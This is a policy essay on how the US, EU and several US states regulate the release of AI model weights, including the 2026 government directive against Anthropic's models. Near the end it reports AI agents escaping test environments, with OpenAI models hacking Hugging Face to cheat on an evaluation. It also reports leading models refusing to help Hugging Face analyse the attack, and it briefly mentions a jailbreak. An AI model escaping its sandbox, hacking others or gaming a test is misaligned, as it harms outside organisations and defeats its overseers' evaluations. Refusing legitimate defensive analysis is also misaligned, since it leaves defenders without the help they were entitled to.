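The Commerce Department next restricted closed weights. On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule dealt with exports of advanced chips, which it limited by quota for most countries. To cover weights, BIS added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of items that may need an export licence.

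The entry covered the parameters of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but preparing the training data did not. BIS chose this threshold because smaller models were already stored worldwide and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts also expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities much easier.

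A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country unless an exception applied. BIS would normally approve applications for 18 allied destinations, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. It would normally refuse applications for anywhere else, because a single diverted copy could spread without limit. Most allied customers would not have needed a licence, because an exception covered companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 destinations. To qualify, they had to meet security requirements for storing the weights. They could store them in a third country, but not in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

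BIS also claimed authority over weights trained abroad if the developer had used advanced chips made with American technology. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States normally counts as an export, known as a deemed export, but BIS waived the licence requirement for people employed by American and allied companies. It put no new restriction on hosted access, so a customer in Brazil could use the most powerful American model through an app as long as the weights stayed where they were.

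### How the best open model moved the threshold

The entry excluded any model whose weights somebody had "published". It also excluded models built by training published weights a little further, which protected people who adapt open models. And it excluded closed models that had taken fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model, judged by a set of common benchmarks. If N is that number of operations, the working threshold was

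threshold = the larger of 10^26 and N

and the extra training that anyone could do on published weights without bringing them under control was

allowance = the larger of 2 × 10^25 and N ÷ 4

The Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, were to determine which open model was the most powerful. A company could classify its own model using official guidance or ask BIS to classify it.

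The reasoning was that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. But this meant any developer in the world could loosen the American control by publishing a strong enough model. The rule thus accounted for foreign availability, which Clinton's 1996 order on encryption had set aside.

### Why a company could publish what it could not export

American export regulations treat unclassified technology as published once somebody makes it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting it on a website open to everyone is enough. Published technology falls outside the regulations, even if they strictly controlled it before.

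This exclusion for published information follows from how export licences work, because refusing a licence is pointless once everyone can have the item. It also keeps export officials out of ordinary science and publishing, and so out of most disputes over free speech. It is not absolute, since the Commerce Department withheld it from encryption software in 1996.

BIS could have restricted open weights too, but decided for the time being that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. It cited their use in safety research and by small firms, which had built many of the leading translation apps on them. The decision made little difference at the time because BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the companies with the most powerful closed models had commercial reasons to guard their weights.

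Because of the exclusion, a company could have given its weights to everybody without a licence, but a more cautious one that gave them only to researchers it had vetted, as Meta first tried to do with LLaMA, would have needed a licence for many of the foreign researchers.

### One model, sold and posted

Suppose a California company uses 2.6 × 10^26 operations to pre-train a model and another 0.4 × 10^26 to fine-tune it, 3 × 10^26 in all. Assume that matching the best open model of the day would take 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

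If a hospital chain in Brazil wanted to buy a copy of a US company's unpublished weights and run the model on its own computers, the company would have to apply for a licence and should expect a refusal. ECCN 4E091 would apply because the weights are unpublished and the model's training compute is above both 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The licence exception would not apply because the chain has its headquarters in Brazil, which is not one of the 18 eligible destinations. The company could still offer hosted access, but patients' records would then pass through computers the hospitals don't own. A German hospital chain that met the security requirements could receive the weights without a licence.

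Now suppose the company posts the same file on Hugging Face for anyone to download. The weights are published, so the entry no longer covers them and the company needs no licence. The Brazilian hospitals can have the model that afternoon, and so can a military laboratory in China. N also rises from 1.5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, which frees every closed model below that figure from the weights control. Anyone who downloads the file can train it further with up to

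(3 × 10^26) ÷ 4 = 7.5 × 10^25

operations and sell the result privately, still outside the control.

The Diffusion Rule restricted transfers that companies already had good reason to limit, but not publication, which is irreversible. A company with a valuable model would rarely give it away to avoid an export licence, but a developer that planned to publish anyway, as Meta often did, could have done so.

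### DeepSeek's release

On 20 January 2025, five days after the rule appeared and on the day Trump revoked Biden's order, DeepSeek published the weights of R1. The model roughly matched o1, OpenAI's leading public reasoning model, on tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which used about 37 billion parameters on each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The Commission's formula gives

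6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

operations for V3's pre-training, about a thirtieth of the American threshold. The training that turned V3 into R1 probably added little to this.

R1 made it hard to set N, the number of operations needed to match the best open model. If officials had used DeepSeek's own figure, N would have been far below 10^26 and the exclusion would have exempted no one. If they had used the number a typical American developer needed to reach the same ability, N would have been much higher. BIS explained the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", which suggests the second approach, but the entry set the limit in operations.

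The release also changed the political debate. NTIA's warning about countries that do not restrict their developers had been hypothetical in July 2024, but now a Chinese company had published a model close to the American frontier. An American ban on open weights would not have stopped the release, and would have removed the American alternatives. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. OpenAI had kept its main models closed for years, but its head, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open weights, and in August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss.

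Some politicians drew the opposite conclusion. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in late January to ban imports of AI technology from China and exports of it to China, and critics pointed out that the bill might make downloading a DeepSeek model a crime. It did not become law. R1 also did not settle how far open models had caught up. Özcan and colleagues call the later evidence mixed, because Meta's Llama 4, released that April, fell short of expectations.

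### The rule's withdrawal

Companies were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Industry and allied governments had protested mainly about the chip quotas, and the decision also covered the control on weights.

The rule's legal status stayed unclear for another eighteen months because its text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. In May 2026 GAO decided that the instruction not to enforce was such a rule, but that the planned repeal was not yet a final action, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the blog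 Chemical Facility Security News, reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office in February and withdrew it in March. As a result, BIS had still not formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule by the middle of the year, according to lawyers at Miller & Chevalier (2026), and some descriptions treat it as in force.

BIS finally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in a rule that mostly concerns Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS states that it never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The repeal deleted ECCN 4E091 but kept a few provisions on chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control list no longer has an entry for model weights, open or closed.

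NTIA's plan to monitor first and restrict later works only if officials can act before open models catch up with closed ones, a lag that Epoch AI put at about four months in May 2026. The Commerce Department took eighteen months to repeal a rule it had already stopped enforcing. Officials can move faster when they issue orders to individual companies, as they did in June 2026, but a general rule on open weights would probably take effect after the models it was meant to stop had been released.

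### The 2025 action plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, firmly favoured open weights, partly because of their value to start-ups, academics and organisations with sensitive data. It also cited competition with China, arguing that open models could become the world's standard in parts of business and research, so the United States needed leading ones "founded on American values".

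The plan left the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". It proposed giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power. NTIA, which had weighed the case for restricting weights a year earlier, would encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use open-weight models.

The administration kept part of the capacity NTIA had asked for. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, was to work with developers on testing advanced models for national security risks, and to examine Chinese models. But the plan did not describe any finding that would lead the government to restrict open weights. Trump had also already revoked the order that required developers to report before release, so the testers would depend largely on what companies chose to show them. In August 2026, the government's new framework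 for voluntary testing before release still exempted open-weight models, though officials told companies that they were considering including them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

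## Release conditions in the European Union and US states, 2024 to 2026

While the US federal government let developers decide whether to release weights, lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois wrote rules for the companies that train the largest models. Some of these rules would let officials or courts stop a release. Others let a company release any model once it has published honest documents about it. Legislators in California and New York passed bills that would have banned dangerous releases, but the laws both states enacted mainly require disclosure.

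To compare the laws, suppose a Californian company with annual revenue of $2 billion spends $200 million on computing power to train a model, using 2 × 10^26 operations. The company's own tests show that the model greatly helps amateurs break into the computers of hospitals and power companies. The company trains the model to refuse such requests and prepares to publish the weights.

### The European threshold and the open-source exemption

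The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold the example exceeds by a factor of 20.

A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, but the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to reclassify a model. The company's duties continue while officials consider its argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This could include a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pre-training used just under 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission is also reviewing the threshold, according to its *General-purpose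 AI obligations under the AI Act*.

The Act's exemption for open-source models is narrow. It frees a developer from writing technical documentation for officials and for companies that build on the model, and a foreign developer from appointing a representative in the EU. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. To qualify, it must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or, like Meta's Llama licences, requires special permission above a certain number of users.

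A model with systemic risk loses the exemption altogether, so the company in the example has the same duties whether it publishes the weights or keeps them private.

### Duties before a European release

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and to assess and reduce the risks that could follow from putting them on the market. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Offering a model as a free download in the course of business counts as putting it on the market, wherever the developer is based, so a Chinese company that publishes weights for Europeans to download can fall under the Act.

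Most of the relevant companies follow a voluntary code of practice that the Commission accepts as a way to comply. Signatories promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they define themselves, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before it reaches the market. Özcan and colleagues note that the code asks open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on the model. Meta, for years the best-known American publisher of weights, refused to sign.

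The company in the example would have had to notify the Commission before training began, because it could foresee crossing the threshold. The Commission lists cyber offence among the systemic risks, so the company would also have to reduce the danger its tests revealed. Refusals would hardly be enough, because users can remove them. Publishing the weights would probably break the Act, but the company doesn't need an official's approval to upload them.

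### Withdrawal, recall and fines

*Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, contains the Commission's strongest power. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found by an official evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may hold talks first and make any commitments the company offers binding. A company that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

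Withdrawing a product usually means stopping further supply, and recalling it means getting back or disabling what people already have. Neither has much effect once people have copied the weights, so the Commission would have to use the power before publication. The words "restrict the making available on the market" could plausibly cover a first release, but the Commission has not tested that reading.

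The European Commission gained its enforcement powers under the AI Act on 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties began. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market by August 2025 into compliance. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical talks as the preferred first step. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

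In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had escaped from the companies' test environments that summer and hacked other organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that officials asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman telling reporters in September that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By 6 December the Commission had only asked both companies for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it might open formal proceedings that month or in January. There is no public sign that it has fined a model developer under the Act or had a model withdrawn.

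These investigations could settle whether the Act's duties apply before a model is on the market. The Act exempts research, and the escapes happened during testing, so legal experts doubted that the Commission could act on them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the duties apply only once a model is on the market, the Commission has little to enforce for open-weight models until the weights are online, when it is too late to withdraw them.

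Later amendments have not changed the 10^25 threshold, the open-source exemption or the power to withdraw models, according to the official text of July 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. The package also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

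How well the Act works depends largely on companies' honesty. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, the Future Society and other campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about training compute and test results.

### California's veto and its replacement

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have forbidden developers to release such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not count, an exclusion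 that resembles NTIA's test of marginal risk.

Under the bill, developers would have judged the risk themselves instead of applying for a licence, and the state's attorney general could have gone to court to stop them or seek penalties. But the bill was much stricter for open weights, because the original developer's safeguards would have had to cover modified versions too, unless somebody had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than that. The company in the example would have had to show that its release was reasonably safe even after hackers had removed the refusals, and its own test results would have been evidence against it.

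Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it is a better reason to cover smaller models as well than to exempt the large ones. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and on 29 September 2025 he signed a different bill, Senate Bill 53, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations.

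California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not ban dangerous releases. Developers must publish a report on each new model by the time of its release. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise those assessments in each report. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The law also protects employees who raise concerns and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

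Under SB 53, the company could publish its model the same day as its report. The report might not mention the cyber tests, because the law counts a cyber attack as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a human hacker may therefore fall outside the definition.

The law can restrain a release in one indirect way, by penalizing a large developer that breaks its own published framework. A promise not to release models with dangerous cyber abilities therefore has some legal force, but the company writes the promise and can revise it as long as it publishes and justifies the change. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also trivial for a company that spent $200 million on one training run.

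### New York before and after amendment

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. It prohibited large developers from releasing a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Developers would have had to put safeguards in place before release. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Atleson of the law firm DLA Piper called this "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

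The ban's reach was uncertain because the act left regulators and courts to interpret "unreasonable risk", as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* noted. The company in the example would have taken a serious legal risk, since it had written evidence of the danger and knew its safeguards were easy to remove.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, which passed them in early 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended law drops the ban. It uses the same thresholds as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final law does not require outside audits. Cooley says the original act required them annually, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* says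 legislators had already cut them from an earlier draft.

New York kept some requirements that go beyond California's. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also file statements with the state and help pay for the office that supervises them. The Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements, but the law does not mention any power to block a release.

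Both versions regulate the theft of model weights more strictly than their publication. The amended law requires a large developer's framework to explain how it secures "unreleased model weights", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer must report an incident if its weights are stolen and someone is hurt, but if it publishes the same weights, it has to provide only the usual report on the model.

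### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, and most of it takes effect in January 2027. It largely follows the California and New York laws and requires incident reports within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The main addition is an annual independent audit, which large developers must commission from 2028. They must publish the auditor's report, with redactions. Cooley (2026) sees a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that the process works.

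An audit would make it harder for the company in the example to hide its cyber results or ignore its own framework. But an auditor checks compliance with the law, which doesn't forbid the release. Audits are also annual, so the report could appear months after the weights are released. Audits would restrain releases more if the law also banned dangerous ones, as California's vetoed bill would have.

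The table applies all these laws to the example and gives the highest penalty for a first violation:

| Law | Could it stop the release? | Highest penalty in the example |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the Commission acts in time | $60 million (3% of revenue) |
| California SB 1047, vetoed | Yes, through a court | $20 million (10% of computing cost) |
| California SB 53 | No | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Yes, through a ban on unreasonable risk | $10 million |
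| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No | $1 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | $1 million |

### Objections from open-source developers

Open-source developers objected most strongly to SB 1047. They argued that it would make them responsible for whatever strangers did with their models, and that an early draft seemed to require a switch that could shut down every copy. Nobody can build such a switch for open weights. The bill's supporters changed the requirement to cover only copies under the developer's control, and added the $10 million limit on responsibility for modified versions. The objection about responsibility still had some force, because most people who fine-tune a model spend far less than $10 million. But only the developer can prevent the harm for all later users at once, which is a good reason to give it the duty.

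Another objection is that safety tests of open models are pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that closed models have the same weakness and that a removable safeguard is still worth having. That only partly answers the objection, because the hosts of closed models have other defences. A better answer is to test open models with their safeguards removed, as attackers would use them. This would show what the weights can do in the wrong hands, which a government needs to know before release.

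MacCarthy argues that Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 is no reason to test it less thoroughly than its closed predecessor, which got into another company's systems during testing. He opposes a general ban on open models but would ban those that fail an assessment.

Critics say governments could not enforce such a ban. Tony Peng, a journalist who covers AI, argues that an American ban would mostly bind law-abiding companies. MacCarthy answers that American law can reach Hugging Face and the cloud providers, and that a ban would push a dangerous model out of mainstream use. Like a takedown, a ban would hinder casual users far more than a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre.

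Developers also worry about the burden on small firms, which the state laws mostly address through thresholds. A company with revenue below $500 million has to publish only a basic report, and a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not covered at all. The compute threshold is also a weakness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the strongest open models of 2026, used about a tenth of that compute in pre-training, so it appears to fall outside all three state laws.

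## American government orders over frontier models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security holes. Until then, the Trump administration had left release decisions to developers. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the announcement led to the executive order Trump signed two months later.

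### The June executive order

Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had publicly compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over worries that the order would make American companies less competitive. He signed it privately on 2 June. By then, officials had cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft.

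The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of frontier models. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and officials then choose those partners together. The order also tells agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, use covered models for defence.

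The tests measure only cyber abilities, so the order would not cover a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. By its own terms, the order also does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or publishing models. An article on the legal site Just Security argued that the president needed a statute to create such a requirement, and that the order cited none. Ten days later the Commerce Department used an existing statute, the export-control law.

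### The directive to Anthropic

In June, Anthropic was offering its new model in two forms. Mythos 5 had the full hacking abilities, and the company had said that a model like it was too dangerous to release broadly. Fable 5, which was available to the public, was the same underlying model with safeguards that blocked most requests for help with hacking.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to make either model available to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its less powerful models kept running.

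Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger, but officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that executives at Amazon and reviewers at the NSA had raised the concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) played it down, describing the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the statement, the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account and the government had given it only verbal evidence.

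The company did not promise that its safeguards would hold. It thought somebody would probably find a general way around them eventually, and it relied on watching for abuse and shutting attackers out quickly. It kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to make this possible. A developer cannot monitor use or shut attackers out in this way once it has published its weights.

Many people suspected a political motive. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company refused Pentagon contract terms that allowed any lawful use, and wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Anthropic is challenging in court. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could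 not tell whether the directive was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme hawkishness about national security.

Others blamed Anthropic for the directive. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, mocked the company for describing its "product as a munition in every press release". He also recalled that the encryption controls of the 1990s had mostly failed. But the encryption program PGP had already spread to other people's computers when customs officers began to investigate it. Fable 5 ran only where Anthropic could switch it off, and the directive took effect within hours.

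### Restoration and GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first, but only to users the government had approved.

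On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. He said that while the restrictions were in place the government had made sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The government obtained these commitments without writing a rule. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

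On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had shown officials the model beforehand, and they had asked it to start with a limited release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, called this "bad news" for customers and said the process was not the best one. The company described the limit as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable procedure. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

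OpenAI complied with a request, and there is no public sign that it received an order like Anthropic's. But two weeks earlier it had seen its main competitor lose its best product overnight. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the risk consultancy Stratfor, attributes the limited launch to government pressure and warns that such delays could help Chinese companies sell competing models.

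### A licence requirement for one company

The Commerce Department usually controls an item by adding it to a public list, or by naming the countries and companies that may not receive it. Its regulations also let BIS, the bureau that runs export controls, send a single company an "is informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The government does not publish the letters, and they often come before a public rule. The breadth of the letter to Anthropic was unprecedented.

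Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item is unacceptably likely to reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thought the models' capabilities gave the worry about foreign intelligence services some basis in fact. But the firm knew of no earlier case in which the government had used such grounds to require licences for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

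The letter covered foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If a French engineer opens a file of controlled model weights in Anthropic's San Francisco office, the company has exported the weights to France. The rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents. It severely restricts AI developers because many of their researchers are foreign. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, predicted that the directive would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home.

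### Is hosted access an export?

The engineer in this example has the weights, so calling that a release of technology is fairly uncontroversial. Ordinary customers of Fable 5 typed questions and received answers, but never saw the weights, architecture or code. The letter could lawfully cover customers only if these exchanges counted as exports of the model.

The record of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggests that giving foreigners online access to a model is not an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they do not receive the underlying technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on this ever since, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 BIS rule excluded merely potential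 access to technology from what counts as a release. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model.

The government's best argument is probably that selling access eventually gives away the technology, since a rival laboratory can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. The essay notes, however, that the existing deemed-export definition covers a program's source code but excludes its object code, the form that machines run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make hosted access one.

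Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested instead that some of a model's answers could count as technology, which export law defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Every answer plainly reaches the user, so this approach would avoid the dispute over what counts as a release. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers would help to make. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents a broader argument for the government's side, that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a model like this is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That is a good reason for Congress to give BIS the power, but it does not show that BIS already has it.

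The House has passed Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Lawler told colleagues that existing controls did not cover remote access. In November, BIS restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres without waiting for the bill. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that the rule adds licence requirements for selling the chips to certain countries and requires data centres to identify their users. The rule governs chips, which are physical goods, so it does not settle whether a model's answer to a foreigner's question is an export.

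On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in the federal district court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's powers. The court might have settled that question, but a week later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, which left no directive to block. The question would arise again if BIS sent a similar letter to another company, which it could still do.

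### Control over access, not publication

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were closed models, so the episode shows only that the government can make a company cut off access. The government never had to prevent publication of the weights, because Anthropic wanted to keep them private. The Diffusion Rule's short-lived control on closed weights, ECCN 4E091, would have required Anthropic to do so for most foreign destinations.

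If Anthropic had posted the weights of Mythos 5 publicly, the exclusion for published information would have applied, and a letter sent afterward would have had no legal or practical effect. Officials would have had to send the letter before the upload and then defend the claim that a licence requirement can stop a company from publishing.

### Kimi K3 and the Chinese open models

In mid-July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports early rankings that placed K3 third on one general index of AI models, second on another, and first on a test of building websites. Moonshot said K3 still trailed the strongest closed models. The American government could not stop the release with a directive like the one to Anthropic, because Moonshot is a Chinese company and needs no American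 licence to publish its own work.

The administration complained more about theft than danger. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models secretly and on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "sanctions and Entity List designations" were possible. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled American goods or technology without a licence. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the list the year before.

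It is uncertain how much of K3's quality came from distillation. Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI and so had no commercial reason to defend Moonshot, did not think distillation could explain K3's quality. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, also thought the importance of distillation was overstated. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that there was no evidence that Moonshot had used Mythos to train K3.

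It is also unclear how the proposed measures would affect the weights. SiliconANGLE describes an Entity List designation as an effective ban on American companies using a laboratory's models without a licence. But the list mainly restricts what people send to a listed company, and somebody who downloads a free file sends the company very little. Sanctions would probably have a wider effect, because banks, cloud providers and platforms such as Hugging Face avoid dealing with sanctioned companies.

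Many American companies opposed a blanket ban. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never asked for one, and that open models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He wanted the government to limit exports of advanced chips, prevent large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. Under his proposal, officials would test an open model like K3 before release, and presumably some models would fail. Nvidia, IBM, Mozilla, Microsoft and Meta went further, arguing in an open letter that open-weight models should face no additional restrictions.

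All of these companies had money at stake. Anthropic sells hosted access to its models, and open models are cheaper competitors. One person close to the administration told Axios that the leading laboratories or their allies lobbied for a ban on open models every few months. That claim is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement unless other laboratories were responsible. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, and it had invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops such models.

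An accident that July gave the opponents a better argument than their own letter. During an evaluation, some OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat. Hugging Face asked the leading American models to help analyse the attack, but they refused to process the malicious code because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on its own computers. This let it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, without sending sensitive data outside the company. Uren concluded that an outright American ban on foreign open models made no sense. But Uren also expected that open models with their safeguards stripped out would manage attacks like this one before long.

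### The unpublished framework

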